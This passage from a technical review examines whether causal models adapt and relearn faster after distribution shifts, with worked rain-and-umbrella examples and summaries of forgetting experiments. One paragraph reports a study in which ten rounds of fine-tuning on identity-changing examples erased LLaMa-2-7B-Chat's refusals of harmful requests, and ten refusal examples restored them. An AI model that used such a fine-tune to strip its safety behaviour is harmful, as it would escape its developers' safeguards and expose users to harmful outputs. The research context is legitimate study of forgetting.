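The last term depends only on umbrella habits, so it does not change with the season. The logit on the left therefore moves by exactly as much as the rain logit, and so does the one for days without an umbrella. They add 7.7 each. The logit of P(umbrella) moves from 1.05 to −1.05 and adds 4.4, for a total of 19.8. The anticausal model is about 2.6 times as far from its target as the causal model. (Le Priol and colleagues store one score per value and make the scores average zero, which halves both distances and leaves their ratio alone.)

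The same reasoning works for any K and gives their first proposition. When the shift changes P(X) and nothing else,

δ(anticausal) ≥ K · δ(causal)

because each of the K columns of P(X given Y) has to make the same move as P(X). Here the distance supports what Bengio and colleagues had inferred from the count, which gives a ratio of K + 1.

The distance between weights also depends on which parameters describe the probabilities. For normally distributed (bell-curve) variables, Le Priol and colleagues proved that the causal model is at least as close after a change to the cause if it uses a particular set called the natural parameters. Gradient descent is hard to analyse in those parameters, so they trained the models with different ones. The causal model then tended to be closer, but not in every case.

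### When the effect's mechanism changes

Suppose instead that the wet-season weather stays the same and the city starts handing out umbrellas by lottery. Each person gets one with probability q, whether or not it rains. This changes one mechanism, P(umbrella given rain or no rain). The causal model has to move both of its umbrella logits to logit q. The anticausal model has to move its umbrella logit there too, and because umbrellas are now independent of rain, it also has to move both of its conditional probabilities of rain to 0.8.

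| Chance of an umbrella, q | Causal distance | Anticausal distance | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27.0 | 25.6 | anticausal |
| 0.30 | 11.1 | 13.2 | causal |
| 0.50 | 9.7 | 10.7 | causal |
| 0.74 | 11.8 | 9.7 | anticausal |
| 0.90 | 19.3 | 11.0 | anticausal |

At q = 0.9, the causal model's logit for rainy days is already right, but its logit for days without rain must change from −2.2 to 2.2. The anticausal model only has to raise its umbrella logit from 1.05 to 2.2 and make two moderate changes to its rain predictions.

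The second proposition covers this case. Write the new distribution of Y as a list of K scores, s. The causal distance minus the anticausal distance is

(K − 1) · (‖s − c‖² − R²)

where c is a point and R a radius, both determined by the old distribution. The causal model is closer if s lies inside the ball of radius R around c, and the anticausal model is closer if it lies outside. In the umbrella city, the ball covers values of q from about 0.07 to 0.61. Le Priol and colleagues summarize the condition as the new distribution of the effect lying close enough to the old one. That summary is misleading here. The old umbrella rate was 0.74, and a lottery with q = 0.74 favours the anticausal model, because its umbrella module is already correct.

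If X and Y were already independent in the old distribution, R is zero and the anticausal model is always at least as close. For example, suppose the city changes the odds of an existing lottery from 0.5 to 0.9. The anticausal model moves one logit and the causal model must move two by the same amount, so the causal distance is twice as long (9.7 against 4.8). The parameter count also gives the correct answer here.

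Counting changed parameters gives the wrong prediction when the shift changes only one row of P(Y given X). Suppose the probability that people take an umbrella when it rains falls from 0.9 to 0.5, while their behavior on dry days stays the same. The causal model has one parameter to change and the anticausal model has three, but the three changes are smaller. The squared distances are 4.83 for the causal model and 4.81 for the anticausal model, so the causal model has no advantage. For larger K, the causal model's advantage should be about a factor of K according to the parameter count, but the formula that Le Priol and colleagues derived puts both distances on the same scale.

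The results are similar with a third variable. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds a common cause of X and Y, such as a person's gender. The causal and anticausal models store the distribution of this variable in the same way, so they are equally far from their targets if only that distribution changes. If X changes, the anticausal model is at least K times as far from its target as the causal model. If Y changes, a ball condition again determines which model is closer. In the paper's experiments, the anticausal model usually adapted faster after a change to Y.

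These results also weaken Bengio and colleagues' 2019 idea of identifying which variable is the cause by seeing which model adapts faster. A change to the effect can make the wrong model adapt faster, so the method needs shifts that mostly change causes, or some way of telling what changed.

### The return to the old distribution

Suppose the wet season returns after a dry season long enough for both models to adapt fully. Each model represents the dry season exactly, so they hold the same joint distribution of rain and umbrellas, although they store it differently. Loss on wet-season data depends only on that joint distribution, so both models are 0.83 nats above the minimum, and the factorization makes no difference to forgetting. An untrained model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 would do better, at 0.56 nats above the minimum.

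Before that point, the causal model even forgets a little faster. After one small step of the same size for both models, the causal model's loss on wet-season data has risen about 23% more than the anticausal model's, because it adapts to the dry season faster.

How far a model must move to recover depends on the factorization. The distance back is 7.7 for the causal model and 19.8 for the anticausal one, in each case the same as the distance out. The table also gives the distance from an untrained model to the wet season, which is used to calculate the savings.

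| | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting of the wet season | 0.83 nats | 0.83 nats |
| Squared distance back to the wet season | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Squared distance from an untrained model | 11.6 | 14.6 |
| Savings, if steps grow in proportion to squared distance | 34% | −35% |

Judged by distance, retraining the anticausal model from scratch would be better than continuing from its dry-season parameters, because its conditional logits have moved so far. The causal model keeps its learned parameters for umbrellas, which shortens the distance by a third.

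Forgetting also poorly predicts how hard it is to recover when we compare different shifts. The lottery with q = 0.9 raises each model's loss on wet-season data by only 0.35 nats, less than half the increase from the change of season. But the causal model's distance back from the lottery is 19.3, two and a half times its distance back from the dry season.

As in the earlier summer-and-winter example, none of the causal model's advantage comes from having seen the wet season before. These small models have only one best setting of the logits for each distribution, so a model that has fully fitted the dry season keeps no trace of the wet one, whereas in the linear example many settings of the weights fitted the second task and could keep a trace of the first. A learner that leaves the dry season early also keeps some of what it learned in the wet season. If its estimated probability of rain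 has fallen only to 0.3 instead of 0.2, the squared distance back to the wet-season logit is 5.0 instead of 7.7.

To do better after full adaptation, a model must store a copy of the old module, and the parameter count measures how much memory that takes. With K = 10, each extra season adds 9 parameters to the causal model and 99 to the anticausal model. Storing five seasons that differ only in P(X) takes 90 + 5 × 9 = 135 parameters in the causal model and 5 × 99 = 495 in the anticausal model.

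The learner then has to choose the right copy. Suppose it has stored rain modules for both seasons and considers them equally likely when the wet season returns. Every rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of the wet season by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every day without rain divides them by 4. Umbrellas add no further evidence, because people's habits are the same in both seasons. The odds reach 64 to 1 when rainy days outnumber the others by three. In the wet season this lead grows by an average of 0.6 per day, so it takes about five days on average to reach three. Estimating the chance of rain from scratch to within 0.01 nats would take about 50 days.

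The evidence accumulates at an average of 0.83 nats per day, the same amount that both models forgot. The larger the loss from using the wrong module, the sooner a learner can detect the error.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice in linear regression. The learner has plenty of data from an old distribution, a few labelled examples from a new one, and a set of candidate predictors, each trained on the old data with different input variables. To predict skin cancer, for instance, one candidate might use only its causes, while another also uses a symptom that may have changed between the two groups of patients.

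Let M be the number of candidates, n the number of new examples, and Δ the *margin*, the difference in error on the new distribution between the best candidate and the others. Kostin and colleagues proved that the learner can match the best candidate if the margin is at least about log(M)/n, provided that the old data are plentiful and the inputs have not shifted too much. If the margin is smaller, no method can reliably get within about Δ of the best candidate's error. Their method reaches this limit by eliminating candidates in stages, whereas picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may need a margin of about 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and the log(M) factor, the simpler method may need a margin of 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

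Kostin and colleagues' candidates are predictors with different inputs, but choosing among saved copies of a module is the same kind of problem. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so a large library needs few more examples than a small one. Two nearly identical copies are hard to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one barely affects performance.

### When the premises fail

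The zero-gradient proposition holds on average, but an update on a single example can still change a module whose mechanism has stayed the same. On a rainy day without an umbrella, a step of size 1 lowers the causal model's estimated probability of an umbrella on rainy days from 0.90 to 0.79, although the umbrella mechanism has not changed. A step of size 0.1 lowers it to 0.89. Later steps tend to pull the estimate back, but it keeps fluctuating around the correct value throughout training. Smaller steps reduce these fluctuations but also slow learning in the module that has to change.

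In Le Priol and colleagues' bound, this noise adds up across modules. Each module contributes up to 2 to G², so a model with d mechanisms has G² = 2d, and the number of steps the bound requires grows in proportion to d. If one mechanism out of a hundred changes, the bound is a hundred times larger for a learner that updates everything than for one that freezes the 99 unchanged modules, even though the distance δ is the same for both. A causal factorization therefore brings its full benefit only if the learner identifies which module to update. The split loss can help, since in the umbrella city only the rain module's part of the loss goes up when the season changes.

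The proposition fails if the model is imperfectly trained before the shift. Only about 20 of 100 wet-season days are without rain, so the model learns umbrella use on those days from very few examples. If it learns an umbrella probability of 0.2 for them instead of 0.1, this error pushes the logit by only 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.02 per day on average during the wet season. In the dry season, days without rain are four times as common, and the push becomes −0.08. The module therefore has to move even though its mechanism has not changed, and the causal model's squared distance rises from 7.7 to 8.3.

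This can become an advantage when the wet season returns. The dry season has many days without rain on which to correct the mistake, so by then the umbrella module is better than it was in the first wet season. The anticausal model has no module that stays valid in both seasons, so it cannot improve in this way.

The condition about direct causes fails if the model leaves one out. For example, if people also leave their umbrellas at home in strong wind, a windier season changes P(umbrella given rain) in a model that ignores wind. The model then has to relearn this mechanism, although people respond to the weather as before. Bengio and colleagues note that a partly correct causal graph still helps, because every module with the right causes keeps its zero gradient when its mechanism stays the same. If the learner has only images or sound, it must first work out what the variables are.

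Even with the right variables, the argument needs a shift that changes few mechanisms. If every mechanism changes, the proposition does not apply to any module. Researchers often assume in their models that few mechanisms change. For example, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) gives each mechanism a probability of changing in a new setting and uses a prior that makes this probability small.

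The most restrictive premise for ordinary neural networks is that modules share no weights. The proof relies on this premise to ensure that a module's parameters affect only that module's part of the loss. Suppose that a single weight raises both the rain logit and the logit for umbrellas on rainy days. In the dry season, the average gradient for this weight is zero from the umbrella part of the loss and 0.6 from the rain part. One gradient step with learning rate 0.5 lowers both logits by 0.3, and the estimated chance of an umbrella on a rainy day falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The step improves the outdated rain mechanism but worsens the umbrella mechanism, which was correct, so the network needs further training to restore it. This is the same gradient conflict that arises between whole tasks, but between mechanisms within one model.

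## Simulations in which the causal variables are given

The mathematical results so far give distances and upper bounds, while simulations measure how fast models adapt. In these simulations, a researcher writes down a causal graph, samples data from it, changes a mechanism and records how quickly each model's loss falls. The models receive the causal variables directly.

### Changing the cause

Bengio and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 with a cause X and an effect Y that each take ten values. They drew P(X) and every row of P(Y given X) at random and trained a causal and an anticausal model on a large sample. They then drew a new P(X), kept P(Y given X) the same, and trained both models on the new data one example at a time. They used 100 starting distributions with 100 changed versions of each, for a total of 10,000 runs.

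The causal model adapted faster. Its lead was largest during the first 10 to 20 examples and then shrank until both models reached the same loss. The causal factorization therefore helps only when the learner has few examples of the new distribution.

The causal model also fit the first distribution faster from scratch. A model that learns everything faster can recover faster without having greater savings.

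### Using adaptation speed to find the cause

Data from a single distribution do not show which of the two variables is the cause, so Bengio and colleagues used the difference in adaptation speed. Their program stores the probability that X causes Y as a logit, γ, which starts at 0 (a probability of 0.5). It then repeats the following episode:

1. Draw a new P(X) and sample 20 pairs of X and Y.
2. Start both models from the weights they had after training on the first distribution.
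3. Let each model predict ten of the pairs, take a gradient step on them, predict the other ten and take a second step.
4. Add up the log-probabilities that each model gave to the 20 pairs. Subtract the anticausal total from the causal total and call the difference Δ.
5. Change γ by the learning rate times σ(γ + Δ) − σ(γ), where σ turns a logit into a probability.

By Bayes' rule, σ(γ + Δ) is the updated probability that X causes Y, given the evidence from the episode. If γ is 0 and the causal total is higher by 2, the updated probability is 0.88. With a learning rate of 1, γ rises by 0.38, which moves the stored probability from 0.50 to 0.59.

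The episodes have to be short, because both models predict equally well once they have seen enough of the new data. With 10 or 100 possible values per variable, the probability settled on the correct direction within 500 episodes. The method also worked when small neural networks replaced the probability tables, and when the variables were continuous. For two vectors with a linear relationship, it worked only if the vectors had enough components. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the causal model's advantage in parameter count, which grows with the number of components.

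In all these experiments, only the cause changed. Bengio and colleagues proved that γ settles on whichever model has the higher average total, so the procedure finds the model that adapts faster, which has the right causal direction only if causal models adapt faster.

### Changing the effect

Le Priol and colleagues tested this with variables that each take 20 values. They changed the cause, X, in some runs and the effect, Y, in others. To change the effect, they gave Y the same new distribution for every value of X, as in the earlier umbrella lottery example. They also included a joint model, which stores one score for each of the 400 combinations of X and Y and has no causal direction. They tuned the learning rate for each model and condition to give the best result after 100 examples.

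They sampled 100 starting distributions from each of two priors. The *dense prior*, which Bengio and colleagues had also used, makes every possible list of probabilities equally likely for P(X) and for each row of P(Y given X). The *sparse prior* puts most of the probability in each row on a few values of Y.

| Starting distributions | What changed | Which model adapted faster |
|---|---|---|
| Dense prior | cause | causal, by a wide margin |
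| Dense prior | effect | anticausal, by a smaller margin |
| Dense prior | average of five changes to each | causal |
| Dense prior | one row of P(Y given X) | neither; the joint model was slightly ahead |
| Sparse prior | cause | causal, slightly |
| Sparse prior | effect | neither |
| Sparse prior | average of five changes to each | neither |
| Sparse prior | one row of P(Y given X) | causal, slightly, and level with the joint model |
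| Normally distributed variables | cause | causal, slightly |
| Normally distributed variables | effect | neither |

The ball condition from the mathematical analysis explains the results for changes to the effect. The causal model starts closer to its target only if the new distribution of Y lies inside a certain ball. Under the dense prior, the squared radius of this ball is about 2.6, while the squared distance from its centre to a randomly drawn new distribution is about 30, so nearly all changes favour the anticausal model. Under the sparse prior, both are around 400, and neither model has a consistent advantage.

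With the sparse prior, a change to the effect also produces very large losses, because many values of Y that had almost no probability become common. The excess loss starts at about 10 nats, ten times as high as after a change to the cause. When Le Priol and colleagues averaged the two kinds of change, these losses hid the causal model's small advantage.

These results refute the original conjecture that the causal model always adapts fastest. The conjecture fails even in a favourable setting, with two variables, a perfect fit to the first distribution and a change to a single mechanism. The causal model is still faster when the cause changes. Under the dense prior, it is also faster on average over equal numbers of changes to the cause and the effect.

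The dense prior has another weakness as a test. P(Y) is an average of many random rows, so it comes out nearly flat, whereas P(X) is a single random draw and is usually uneven. One can therefore guess that the variable with the flatter distribution is the effect. Le Priol and colleagues found that this rule is wrong about 40% of the time for variables with two values, but only 0.1% of the time for variables with ten. In the ten-value simulation of Bengio and colleagues, the causal direction could thus be inferred from the first distribution alone.

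The simple form of the argument is still used despite these results. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) repeats the claim that, with a non-causal factorization, "the whole learned model needs to be fine-tuned" after a shift.

### Counting changes instead of timing them

In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) find the causal direction without measuring how fast a model adapts. For every candidate graph, they test which of its conditional distributions differ between each pair of datasets, and they choose the graph with the fewest differences. With two variables, a change to one causal mechanism normally changes both parts of the anticausal factorization, so the causal graph has one difference and the anticausal graph has two, whether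 the cause's mechanism or the effect's mechanism changed.

This fails for the umbrella lottery with a 74% chance, because the lottery leaves P(umbrella) unchanged. P(rain given umbrella) and P(rain given no umbrella) both change, but they belong to one conditional distribution, so each factorization has one change and the count is tied. Perry and colleagues exclude such coincidences by assumption.

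Perry and colleagues tested the method on random graphs of six variables, with five datasets in which half of the mechanisms had changed. When they assumed error-free statistical tests and added more datasets, the method recovered the direction of every arrow. Pooling all the datasets before testing gave no more information than a single distribution, because over many datasets nearly every mechanism changes at least once. The method worked less well when changes were very rare or very common. They also note that sparse change is hard to verify in practice.

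Their method separates two questions that adaptation speed combines, whether the causal graph can be found and whether a model relearns quickly. Sparse changes can reveal the graph even when the causal model isn't the fastest to adapt, but a correct graph does not guarantee quick relearning.

### Graphs of ten and twenty variables

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) used larger graphs in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*. All their models share an architecture in which a separate small neural network, or module, predicts each variable from some or all of the others. The six training methods differ in which inputs a module may use and in the training objective.

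| Training method | Inputs to each module |
|---|---|
| Plain training | all other variables |
| Meta-learning, which trains weights that adapt well after one gradient step | all other variables |
| True causal graph given | the variable's direct causes |
| Reversed causal graph given | the variable's direct effects |
| Graph given without directions | direct causes and direct effects |
| Graph learned from data | the direct causes found during training |

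They created each shift by drawing the value of one variable uniformly at random, which cuts its link to its causes. They then tested the models on shifts that had not occurred in training.

Even before any adaptation, the models restricted to part of the graph did better than the two that used all variables when training data were scarce. The gap was larger with 20 variables than with 10, and larger when the graphs had fewer connections. With 1,000 training examples, all six models had similar average losses.

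The average hid a weakness of the non-causal models. Suppose rain causes umbrellas, and someone starts handing out umbrellas at random. A module that predicts rain from umbrellas now makes large errors, while a module that uses only the causes of rain is unaffected. Scherrer and colleagues found that, on the direct causes of the changed variable, the causal models kept their accuracy but the non-causal models sometimes failed badly. The non-causal models did better on the changed variable itself and on variables without causes, because they could use a variable's effects to predict it.

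### Updating only the affected module

Scherrer and colleagues next trained the models on a few examples from each new distribution. They compared three ways of adapting:

- updating every module;
- updating only the module of the changed variable, which the program either knows or has to predict;
- updating every module by a different amount, with larger updates for modules that have a higher loss on the new data.

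They plotted the results as curves and described the sizes of the gaps mostly in words. Models restricted to part of the graph adapted "considerably faster" than those that used all variables, but the causal models were only slightly faster than the other restricted models. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having fewer inputs, which makes a model less likely to overfit a small sample. Models that used all variables did overfit when they had few adaptation examples, sometimes after a single gradient step.

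Scherrer and colleagues also measured the gradients in each module. With one to ten examples, the models that used all variables received large updates in modules whose variable was unchanged. In the causal models, the updates were concentrated in the module of the changed variable. With enough training and adaptation data, updating every module of a causal model gave nearly the same result as updating only the affected one, as the zero-gradient proposition predicts. Updates were also concentrated in models trained on the reversed graph, so concentrated updates do not show that a model has the right causal direction.

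Restricting the update helped most when data were scarce. On graphs of ten variables, updating every module for ten gradient steps on a few examples led to overfitting, whereas updating only the affected module avoided it and gave a loss that kept falling as examples were added. The weighted method did almost as well without knowing which variable had changed.

That last result depends on the kind of shift they used. The weighted method gives the largest update to the module with the highest loss, and a variable drawn uniformly at random is as hard to predict as a variable can be. With other shifts, the largest update could go to the wrong module. Suppose it rains on half of all days, so the rain module's loss is always about 0.69 nats. People then start taking an umbrella on 80% of rainy days instead of 90%, and on 20% of dry days instead of 10%. The umbrella module's loss rises from 0.33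 to 0.54 nats, but the rain module's loss is still higher, so the rain module would receive the larger weight even though the weather has not changed. Comparing each module's loss with its loss on the old data would avoid this error.

Knowing what changed also helps in theory. Kostin and colleagues show that, for linear models with large shifts, a learner that knows the causal graph and which variables shifted may have only one candidate predictor to consider. Without that knowledge, many candidates remain and the guarantee is weaker.

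### Later work on finding and editing what changed

*Evolving Causal Regulatory Networks (ECR-Net)* (2026) points out that most methods use sparse shifts to select one causal structure and do not make small edits to a model when something changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, study such edits for a system that acts on its surroundings. Each entry in the system's memory records what an action affects, under which conditions, by how much and after what delay. After a change, the system checks its entries against new observations, retests those that often give wrong predictions and leaves the rest alone.

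Zhang and colleagues calculated how many checks this takes. Let n be the number of entries, Δ the difference between the error rates of changed and unchanged entries, and δ the accepted chance of a mistake. It is enough to check each entry m times, where

m ≥ 2 ln(n/δ) / Δ²

For example, if changed entries are wrong 90% of the time, unchanged ones are wrong 10% of the time, and a 5% chance of a mistake is acceptable, a memory of 20 entries needs 19 checks per entry and a memory of 200 needs 26. Without any such signal, the system has to guess which entries to retest. If two of 20 entries have changed and it retests five at random, it has about a 5% chance of including both.

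They also tested adaptation on TD-MPC2, a neural network that predicts the effects of actions in simulated control tasks. After a change, it predicted the direction of an actuator's effect correctly only 5.7% of the time. Local updates that used five states per actuator raised this to 94.8% without harming predictions of unchanged responses. This is much stronger evidence for selective updating than the small differences between causal and other restricted models in the simulations of Scherrer and colleagues. However, the experiment tests whether the learner updates the right part and does not compare causal with anticausal factorizations.

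*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) tested a causally informed model on a simulated wheeled robot. After 250 steps, the simulator changed how the robot responded to its controls, with no signal to the model. The model's next-step prediction accuracy fell by only 0.010 when the change affected turning and 0.016 when it affected forward speed. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on recent data.

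*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that can handle a wide range of known local shifts without retraining must have learned the underlying causal network. The agent receives a description of each shift in advance, so the theorem is about what the agent must know, not how quickly it learns.

### What happens on a return

The simulations of Bengio, Le Priol, Scherrer and their colleagues end once the learner has adapted to the new distribution, as do those of Lin and colleagues with a third variable. On the simulated robot, the controls stayed altered after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues define adaptation as a single change from an old set of mechanisms to a new one. Bengio and colleagues started every episode with the weights from the first distribution, but their program reloaded those weights from storage, so the models never had to relearn that distribution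 from data.

A module can take longer to return to an earlier setting of its weights than it took to leave it, even though the distance is the same. Suppose a single module predicts a yes-or-no event and correctly gives it a probability of 0.9. The true probability then falls to 0.5 and later returns to 0.9. With a step size of 0.1 and the average gradient at each step, the module needs about 90 steps to get within 0.01 nats of the best loss after the change, and about 120 steps after the return. The return is slower because the gradient shrinks more quickly as the module's prediction approaches 0.9 than as it approaches 0.5.

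The amount to relearn can also differ. When Le Priol and colleagues changed the effect, Y took on a single new distribution for all values of X, with 19 free parameters. The old mechanism has 20 rows and 380 free parameters, so a learner that discarded it would need far more data on the return than it needed after the change. The same applies to the random values that Scherrer and colleagues assigned. The affected module only had to learn to ignore its inputs, but on a return it would have to relearn how its variable depends on its causes.

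Updating only the affected module should limit how much a model must relearn when it returns to earlier data, because all the other modules keep their weights. A network that overfitted a few new examples in every module would have to correct them all. Scherrer and colleagues' results make this likely, but they did not measure it in their simulations. The system Zhang and colleagues describe keeps no copy of an entry it replaces, so returning to earlier data would require another round of checks and retests.

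How long the models train on the second distribution also matters. Bengio and colleagues gave their models only 20 examples per episode, after which both models would still retain much of what they had learned from the first distribution. The model that adapts faster would have moved further from the first distribution but might also return to it faster, and the published adaptation curves do not show which effect is larger. An experiment that returns the models to the first distribution would therefore have to vary how long they train on the second, and it would need both of the controls for a savings claim.

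## Experiments on what trained networks lose and how they recover it

Unlike the simulations, some experiments on trained networks return to the old data. Others look for knowledge that no longer shows in a network's answers. Most use ordinary networks without separate modules, so they show how much such networks keep by default.

### Early evidence of savings

The arithmetic network of Hetherington and Seidenberg relearned the ones faster than it learned the unfamiliar threes. The same 1989 paper also describes a network that turned the spellings of 2,897 one-syllable words into pronunciations. After 250 passes through the list, they trained it 20 times on PINT alone, which raised its error on TINT. Two more trials on TINT brought that error lower than it had been before the PINT training. They did not measure, as a control, how quickly the network learned a word it had never seen, so it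 may have recovered quickly because it knew thousands of other words.

Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that forgetting looked catastrophic largely because McCloskey and Cohen had trained in strict blocks. In another simulation, they phased new sums in while phasing old ones out, and the network still answered 91% of the sums involving 1 correctly 35 passes after it had last trained on them.

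Plantinga and colleagues' speech experiment and Zhou's study of single facts, both with stricter controls, confirmed only modest savings, of under 20%. A few reminders are therefore not always enough to restore a lost skill.

### Which layers change

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) tested whether forgetting affects all layers of a network equally. They split ten categories of small photographs into two tasks of five and trained three types of image network on one task and then the other. Each task had its own output layer, so the answers to the two tasks did not compete.

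They first scored how similarly each layer represented the same images before and after the second task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower layers, nearest the input, hardly changed, while the higher layers changed a lot. In another test, they froze the lowest layers during the second task, and the network learned that task almost as well. Finally, after training the network on both tasks, they reset some layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest layers raised accuracy on the first task much more than resetting the lowest ones.

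The reset copies old weights back from storage, so it shows where the damage is but not whether the damaged layers kept anything. It also shows that the lower layers still supplied features the old upper layers could use. The same pattern of change appeared when the categories stayed the same and only the kinds of image within them changed.

Plantinga and colleagues found further evidence that lower layers retain old knowledge. They exchanged layers between the network that had switched from German to French and the one that had learned only French, then trained the combined networks on German. The advantage in relearning speed disappeared without the earliest layers of the network that had once learned German. This result links surviving features to faster relearning, which the layer resets could not do.

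Whether retraining can repair a damaged layer depends on how its features have moved. In the model of Masip and colleagues, where each feature is a direction in a layer's activity, a feature may turn to a new direction but stay separate from the others. Adjusting the later layers then recovers it. If it moves towards another feature, the two become harder to tell apart, and later layers cannot undo this. Their measure of separateness, the capacity of feature i, is

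Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where φᵢ is the vector for feature i and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i. For two features of length 1, the capacity is 1 at a right angle, 0.8 at 60 degrees and 0.57 at 30 degrees. Two networks could lose the same accuracy for these two different reasons, and only one of them would recover cheaply.

### Task similarity and the kind of change

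Ramasesh and colleagues also varied how similar the two tasks were, and the results at first seemed to conflict. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task used objects than when it used animals. But when a network first learned two animal and two object categories, a second task with objects made it forget the original object categories more than the animal ones.

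They explain both results by how the network represents the images. Training only on objects doesn't push a network to represent animals differently, so its representations of animals overlap with those from the old task, even though the two need different answers. The four-category network has learned to separate animals from objects, so training on objects hardly affects its features for animals.

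A simplified model makes this precise. Suppose that the features stay fixed after the first task and only the last layer learns. One training step then changes the network's output for an old image x by

Δf(x) = −η · Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over the new images x′, η is the step size, and ∂L/∂f(x′) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for x′. The overlap Θ(x, x′) is each feature's activity on x times its activity on x′, summed over all features. If an old image shares no active features with the new images, Θ is zero and the output for the old image does not change. If the tasks are identical, the output changes but performance on the old task keeps improving. Forgetting is therefore worst between these two extremes, as in the linear account of repeated tasks.

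Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by mixing the first task's data with new data in different proportions, and found that forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity. They also added a third category of assorted other images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce later forgetting. The similarity between two tasks therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data.

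The evidence is less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained a program to reach a goal in as few steps as possible on a graph, a set of points joined by links. Graham then trained it on a second graph task and measured how much worse it had become at the first. Over a hundred trials, forgetting varied widely with both the similarity and the complexity of the tasks, and similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. The similarity scores were unevenly spread, so a real effect could have gone undetected.

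Graham's program used a table instead of a neural network to store the expected reward of each action at each point. Learning one entry does not directly change the others, so the program forgets mainly by overwriting entries that both tasks use. The experiment therefore does not test the overlap between learned features that Ramasesh and colleagues studied.

*Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (Zhang, Dou and Wu, 2022) studies a kind of change closer to the causal proposal. The researchers made up a series of prediction tasks, each built from a set of low-level features and a new rule for combining them. Odd-numbered tasks used one set of features and even-numbered tasks used another, so each set returned every other task. The researchers then compared the weights in the network's first layer with the true features.

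The learned features moved closer to the true ones in every task that used them and drifted away in every task that did not. The similarity levelled off at about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. An ordinary network therefore lost some of what it had learned about one part of the process that generates the data, even though that part later returned unchanged. The experiment measures similarity, so it does not show how many steps each return saved.

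### Recovery after brief retraining

Performance can also drop sharply while the underlying knowledge remains intact. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an experiment in which retraining could not teach the model the answers it would be tested on. The experiment used 200,000 invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer. A language model was trained on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. During this last stage, accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

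Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model for one pass through half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday does not reveal another's, so a model that had lost the facts would score close to zero. The model scored nearly 100% when retraining began within the first 150 steps and 96% when it began at the end of training on the new people. This test was also stricter than the one that showed the fall to 10%, because it required the whole answer to be correct rather than only the first word or word fragment.

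The facts had therefore survived, but the model had lost the ability to use them to answer questions, an ability Zheng and colleagues call task alignment. Their test does not measure how much retraining a model needs to recover, because every model got one full pass, even if it needed fewer steps.

They also tested safety training. The chat model LLaMa-2-7B-Chat at first refused all the harmful requests in a test set. After ten rounds of training on ten examples that changed its stated identity, it refused none of them. Ten rounds on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This seems to be much less training than the original safety training took, but the experiment needs another control, because a similar model that had never had safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

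*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that recovering from spurious forgetting often takes only 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes, whereas recovering from true forgetting takes extensive retraining on the full dataset. It attributes the difference to shallow alignment, meaning that training for a task mostly affects the first few words or word fragments of an answer. In that case, retraining only the output layers can be enough.

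Zheng and colleagues' results also revise the earlier view of which layers matter. When they froze the lowest layers and the input embeddings during training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions ended at up to 44%, compared with 11% without freezing. The model still learned the new questions almost perfectly. They attribute the forgetting to small changes in the bottom layers that accumulate as they pass upwards. In the image networks, by contrast, most of the damage was in the higher layers. The experiments differ in the type of network and data, and the image networks had a separate output layer for each task. A change could also start in one layer and be corrected in another during retraining.

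### Collapse, recovery and erosion

A network can even recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a small language model on two groups, A and B, of 2,000 invented people each. For each attribute, such as hometown, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for people in A and the other for people in B. The model learned both groups together, then trained on 500 new people without seeing A or B again.

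If the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot A and B slowly and steadily. If they came only from B's half, the model kept most of its recall of B at first, but its recall of A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** recall of A dropped quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- **Recovery:** recall of A partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
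- **Erosion:** recall of A then declined slowly and did not return.

The recovery shows that the facts about A were still in the weights when recall of them was lowest. The new training could not have taught these facts, because they are random and unrelated to the new people, so the experiment needs no control for that. The recovery does not measure how many steps of retraining on A the network would need.

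### The common shift

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much smaller model, which stores each fact as a link from a *key*, the question, to an answer. They represent the key of fact i as

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

Here μ is a part that all keys share, eᵢ is a random part specific to the fact, and α sets the strength of the shared part. The questions "What is Ann's hometown?" and "What is Bo's hometown?" share most of their words, so their keys overlap. The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get an internal state hᵢ. It then rescales this state to a fixed length (*normalization*) and computes a score for each possible answer.

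Training on a new fact changes the matrix and so moves the state of every fact with an overlapping key. Any two keys overlap by about α. If δ̄ is the average error on the new facts, as a gradient at their internal states, the state hₐ of an old fact therefore moves as

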